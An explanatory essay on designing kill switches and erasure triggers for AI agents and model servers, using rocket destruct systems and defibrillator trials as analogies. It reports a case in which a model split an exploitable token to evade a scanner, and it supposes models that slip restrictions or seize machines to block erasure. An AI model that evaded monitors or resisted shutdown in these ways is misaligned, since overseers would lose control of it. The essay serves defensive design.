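The simplest measure is to stop only the part that looks dangerous. MuleSoft's kill switch can halt anything from one request to a whole company account. The company says that most platforms can only shut down the whole environment an agent runs in, which also stops every healthy agent there. MuleSoft's switch also has a "Restore" command that is supposed to return a halted agent to its exact earlier state. MuleSoft argues that a false alarm then wastes only seconds, so it becomes rational to act early on a suspicion. MuleSoft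 is describing its own product, and restoring an agent does not bring back a customer who gave up waiting, but the argument does follow from the threshold formula.

Stopping only the intended agent takes preparation. In its documentation, MuleSoft tells customers to register every agent under a unique name and ID so that a halt reaches the right one. To be sure of stopping an unregistered agent, an operator may have to stop much more than that agent.

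A narrow halt also misses any danger that has already spread. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and halting one for an hour costs $10. One alarm in 100 is true, and in a tenth of the true alarms, other agents are compromised too. Halting the whole account instead of one agent costs almost $10,000 more and helps after only one alarm in 1,000. Halting the account immediately is worthwhile only if stopping the spread would avert at least $10 million of harm. Otherwise the company should halt the one agent, look for signs of spread, and widen the halt if it finds any.

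Blocking a single request can be too narrow even when only one agent is involved. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a scanner blocked a model from using an authentication token it had found a way to exploit. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. The user reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false, though, as with the 30-minute rule, the person deciding usually wants the work finished. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

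A narrow halt isn't always reversible. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a safeguard that stops one conversation, with no general way to resume it. The monitor reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the halt, and the halt doesn't undo it. The guide tells developers to keep their own records and check what the agent has already changed.

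A safeguard can warn people before it halts an agent. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard against agents that repeatedly process the same record. It sends the owners a series of alerts and disables the agent if the repetitions pass a daily limit. This suits a fault that wastes money slowly, but an agent that is stealing data could finish before the second alert.

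### Arming before firing

A rocket's flight termination system destroys it, or at least stops its engines, if it strays towards people. The Range Commanders Council's *FTS Commonality*, a safety standard for US test ranges, requires that nobody be able to call off a termination once it has begun, so any protection against mistakes has to work before that point.

The Space Shuttle's boosters had two safeguards of this type, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*. About five minutes before ignition, ground controllers armed a device between the detonator and the main charge. To destroy the boosters in flight, the safety officer would send an "arm" command several times, wait one second, and then send a "fire" command several times. The charge would cut each booster's case open along 70% of its length.

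Requiring two steps makes false firing rarer but adds another step that can fail. Designers can compensate by building a second, separate circuit. Suppose each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake during a flight and the same chance of failing to close when needed, and all faults are independent.

| Design | Chance of firing by mistake | Chance of failing to fire |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
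| One circuit with "arm" and "fire" switches | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Two circuits with one switch each | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two circuits with two switches each | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

Either circuit can destroy the rocket alone, so a false firing can be prevented only by extra switches within each circuit, not by a second circuit. In a bulletin on reusing these systems for crewed flight, NASA (2023) warns that commercial systems for uncrewed rockets guard well against failing to fire but lack NASA's standard protections against firing by mistake. The US Space Force, which runs the launch range, allows the arming switch to be in ground equipment and to stop being used once the ground crew has left. After that, a false firing wouldn't threaten the ground crew or the public.

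Mistakenly firing a rocket's self-destruct system on a crewed flight would kill the astronauts. For these flights, NASA requires that the system not fire by mistake even after two faults, and recommends arming it only when firing is imminent. For other flights, the Range Commanders Council lets the launch operator formally accept the risk that a single fault could destroy its rocket.

An AI eraser could work the same way. A monitor's alarm would pause the system and arm the eraser, which would fire only after a separate signal. If the same monitor sent both signals, one mistake would still erase the system. If the second signal came from a person, a thief who had the machine might be able to prevent the erasure just by cutting the machine's connection before that person answered.

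### A wrongful firing and a late one

In May 2017, safety officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes into a normal flight. SpaceNews reports that a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment that translated the rocket's radio signals for the officials, which corrupted its position data. The trigger was a "data loss time out", according to Hawkes Bay Today, and the officials followed standard procedure. Rocket Lab's separate telemetry showed the rocket on course. The U.S. Army's *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone*, which gives the safety team's account, also describes the trajectory as safe and nominal.

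Separate arm and fire commands don't help when the people who send both rely on the same bad data. The officials had good reason to treat missing tracking data as a sign of danger, since a rocket that nobody can track might be heading anywhere. A second data source could have saved the flight, but the officials would have needed to know that it was accurate and that the launch company, which did not want to lose its rocket, could not alter it.

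The loss was bearable because this was a test flight with no commercial payload. The data had also reached the ground before the rocket broke up, so Rocket Lab could find the cause. Its chief executive, Peter Beck, said of the repair, "You literally tick a box in some software." The next Electron flew the following January.

SpaceX's Starship had the opposite problem in April 2023. The rocket left its planned path and its automatic safety system issued the destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the command came about 40 seconds late. By the FAA's account, the fault lay between the command and the break-up, so testing the decision rule alone would not have found it. The FAA required 63 corrective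 actions, including more testing of the safety system.

The FAA requires greater reliability from systems whose failure would cause more harm. Under guidance in the Federal Register (2025), the stricter rules apply if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, and looser rules apply if it would cause between 0.001 and 0.01.

### Approval by several people

On US test ranges, the range's own safety staff operate the destruct console, and the launch operator may not activate the destruct system without their approval. This keeps the decision away from people who would lose money by destroying the rocket, but gives it to people who lose much less if they destroy one needlessly. A company that used this arrangement for erasing an AI system might therefore want both groups to agree first.

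Suppose each approver wrongly agrees to erase after 10% of false alarms and wrongly refuses after 10% of true ones. If two people must both agree, they wrongly approve erasure after 1% of false alarms and wrongly block it after 19% of true ones. If any two of three are enough, both error rates are 2.8%.

Two-out-of-three approval still lets through many false erasures when false alarms are common. In the earlier example of a monitor with about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones a year, it would allow about 28 false erasures alongside 9 justified ones. Alarm fatigue would make the approvers less careful, and they would often make the same mistakes if all three read the same summary. Approval works better as a last step, after other checks have removed most of the false alarms.

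Approval also takes time. An automatic pause can hold the system while the approvers confer, so their delay does little more than leave machines idle. The company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If the step awaiting approval is irreversible, the system should stay paused.

### Locking data with a recoverable key

If a protected copy of a server's encryption key exists elsewhere, erasing the key from the server only locks the data, and the owner can recover it after a false trigger. But that copy is a target, because anyone who obtains both it and the machine can undo the lock. Someone might break into where it is stored, bribe its keeper or get a court order. An attacker could also set off the lock on purpose, wait for the company to send the key, and intercept it or pose as the employee who asked for it. The keeper should therefore release the key only to a machine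 that someone has inspected, and only after confirming the request through a separate channel. Splitting the key among several keepers makes theft harder, but it can make sabotage easier, as with Petrie's signing keys.

Whether the copy is worth the risk depends on what the lock protects. Suppose a model's only saved weights would cost $100 million to recreate, and the lock has a 1% chance each year of being triggered by mistake. A copy of the key then saves an average of $1 million a year. If a thief who obtained the model could do $5 billion of harm, the copy is worth keeping only if it raises the yearly chance of such a theft by less than 1 in 5,000.

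The copy is often unnecessary, because a server that runs a model for customers usually loads the weights from a central store. The company can erase the server's key permanently and load the weights again under a new one. The central store needs protection whether or not the company does this.

### Testing in silent mode

To find out how often a trigger would fire by mistake, a company can run it in a silent mode, where it receives real data and records each time it would have fired but cannot act. Staff then examine those cases and count the false ones. The same approach works for hardware if the manufacturer leaves the destructive charge disconnected.

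A trigger provides no protection while it is inactive. The company can reduce this loss of protection by keeping a milder safeguard active, for instance by letting the monitor pause runs while the eraser is inactive.

The company should set a maximum false-trigger rate before it looks at the results. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false triggers in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n trials produce no false triggers, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

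The company therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a false trigger to show that fewer than one run in 10,000 sets one off. At 100,000 runs a year, that takes less than four months. The trigger has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. With a true rate of one in 100,000, it would still fail 26% of the time. If the company allows one false trigger in the test, it needs about 47,000 runs.

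The company should also choose the length of the test in advance. A trigger with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each test, so if the company repeated the test 14 times, the trigger would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

Some limits are too strict to test in practice. If the company would accept only one false erasure in ten years, the rate must be below one in a million runs, and proving that would take 3 million runs, or 30 years. Testing a limit of one false pause in 1,000 runs takes 11 days. The company can therefore use silent mode to justify letting a trigger pause long before it can justify letting it erase.

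Testing the parts separately makes the task look harder still. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several results. Suppose a device has ten tamper sensors, and none fires falsely in 30,000 days. Adding the sensors' ten separate limits gives an upper limit of one false trigger per 1,000 days for the device, while treating the device as a whole gives one per 10,000 days from the same data.

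The rule of three also assumes that future runs will resemble the tested ones, which may not be true after the model changes or during a deliberate attack. Counting false triggers doesn't show how many attacks the trigger misses, so the company has to plant simulated attacks to measure that. If the trigger catches all 300 of 300 simulated attacks, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for attacks of that kind.

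A safeguard's action needs testing as well as the decision to trigger it, as Starship's late break-up showed. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work. TechTarget recommends shutdown drills that measure the response time and check that the agent has lost its credentials.

Even for rocket destruct systems, the US standard accepts compliance with its rules for design, component tests and preflight checks in place of a count of successful firings. It requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, which would take about 3,000 successful firings in a row to demonstrate. NASA reported more than 70 Shuttle flights without a failure of the boosters' destruct system. By the rule of three, that shows only that the rate of false firings was below about 4% per flight. It is little evidence that the charges would have worked when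 needed, because hardly any of those flights needed them.

### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms and treats them with rapid electrical pulses or a shock. It sometimes treats a harmless rhythm by mistake. In 2012, Moss, Schuger and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested whether the devices should be slower to act.

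The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. The conventional setting treated rates of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds and higher rates after one second. The high-rate setting treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. The delayed setting waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more.

Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate treatment was 79% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed setting. The risk of death was 55% lower in the high-rate group and 44% lower in the delayed group, though the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

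Patients in these groups also had fewer correct treatments, with no increase in harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. It also suggests that the pulses may do harm, and calls the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, later described the cause of the fall in deaths as "incompletely evaluated". The manufacturer Boston Scientific paid for the trial.

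Other trials support the main finding. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, cite one in which less aggressive settings cut the share of patients who received a shock in the first year from 17% to 9%, without increasing fainting from abnormal rhythms. They call such settings the "contemporary standard".

Waiting can leave dangerous heart rhythms untreated. In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty even though this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias", according to Stuart, in *AHA*. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (2017) examines ten patients whose working devices did not treat ventricular fibrillation, which soon kills, in time, and five of them died. The devices'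 own features had interacted badly with the recommended settings in several ways, and the paper warns that settings tested on one maker's devices may not be safe on another's.

A wearable defibrillator warns the patient before giving a shock, and the patient can hold it off by pressing buttons. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European study of 781 patients, 22 of whom held off a total of 47 treatments. In 24 of those episodes, the device had correctly detected a dangerous type of rhythm, but the patient was still well enough to press the buttons. The design works because someone who urgently needs the shock is usually unconscious and can't stop it. A similar button on an AI chip would be useless if a thief could press it to stop the chip from being disabled.

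The trial's numbers don't transfer to AI. Many fast heart rhythms end without treatment, whereas an agent that is stealing data has no reason to stop. An attacker might also learn how long a safeguard waits before acting, which has no equivalent in a heart. The false treatments in the trial may have harmed patients directly, while a brief pause does little damage to most AI work.

The method transfers better. A company could randomly assign its runs to different thresholds and compare the total losses, including harm from missed dangers, instead of assuming that the most sensitive setting is the safest. The trial should use pauses, since erasures would destroy work. It would mostly teach the company about common, minor misbehaviour, because if only ten runs a year were dangerous, even a large difference in missed dangers could be due to chance.

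### When an irreversible action is defensible

An automatic action that nobody can undo is easiest to defend when three conditions hold:

- An adversary holds the device, so its owner can't simply pause it and investigate.
- The adversary could extract its secrets faster than anyone could review the alarm.
- The owner can replace whatever the action destroys.

A stray uncrewed rocket meets a version of these conditions. There is no adversary, but nobody can regain control of the rocket, it could reach a town within seconds, and its owner can build another. A rocket carrying astronauts fails the third condition because the crew cannot be replaced, which is why NASA demands much more protection against a false firing.

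Suppose armed men seize a running AI server from a data centre, and its memory contains a company's model weights in readable form. A skilled team might copy them before the company found out what had happened. The company also has the weights in its central store. All three conditions hold, so the server should erase its keys and clear its memory when its sensors detect the break-in. If the intruder turns out to be a technician who forgot to report a repair, the company loses some unfinished work and a few hours.

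Destroying the server's chips as well is harder to justify, because once the keys and the readable weights are gone, it adds protection only if the thieves could otherwise remove a licence lock and use the chips.

Other circumstances can also rule out erasure. If the server holds the only copy of a hospital's specially trained model, the hospital couldn't replace it, so it should make a protected backup before switching on the eraser. If police seize the server under a warrant, automatic erasure could destroy evidence that the owner may want hidden.

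Suppose a monitor reports that a model in training is trying to get around its restrictions. The company still has the machines, so it can cut their network connections, pause the run and take as long as it needs to investigate. The latest weights may represent weeks of work, and they are the best evidence of whether the alarm was true. None of the three conditions for erasing them is met, so the trigger should not erase anything.

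After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause was broad, but it targeted the capabilities that created the danger. OpenAI soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, and when it began moving paused work to safer environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

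The case for erasing is stronger if the model has taken control of some of the company's machines, because the model is then an adversary that at least partly holds the device. But the model could block an erase command sent through those machines. Cutting the power and the network from outside is more likely to work, and it leaves the stored weights intact. If investigators then conclude that the model is too dangerous to keep, the company can delete it after copying the evidence.
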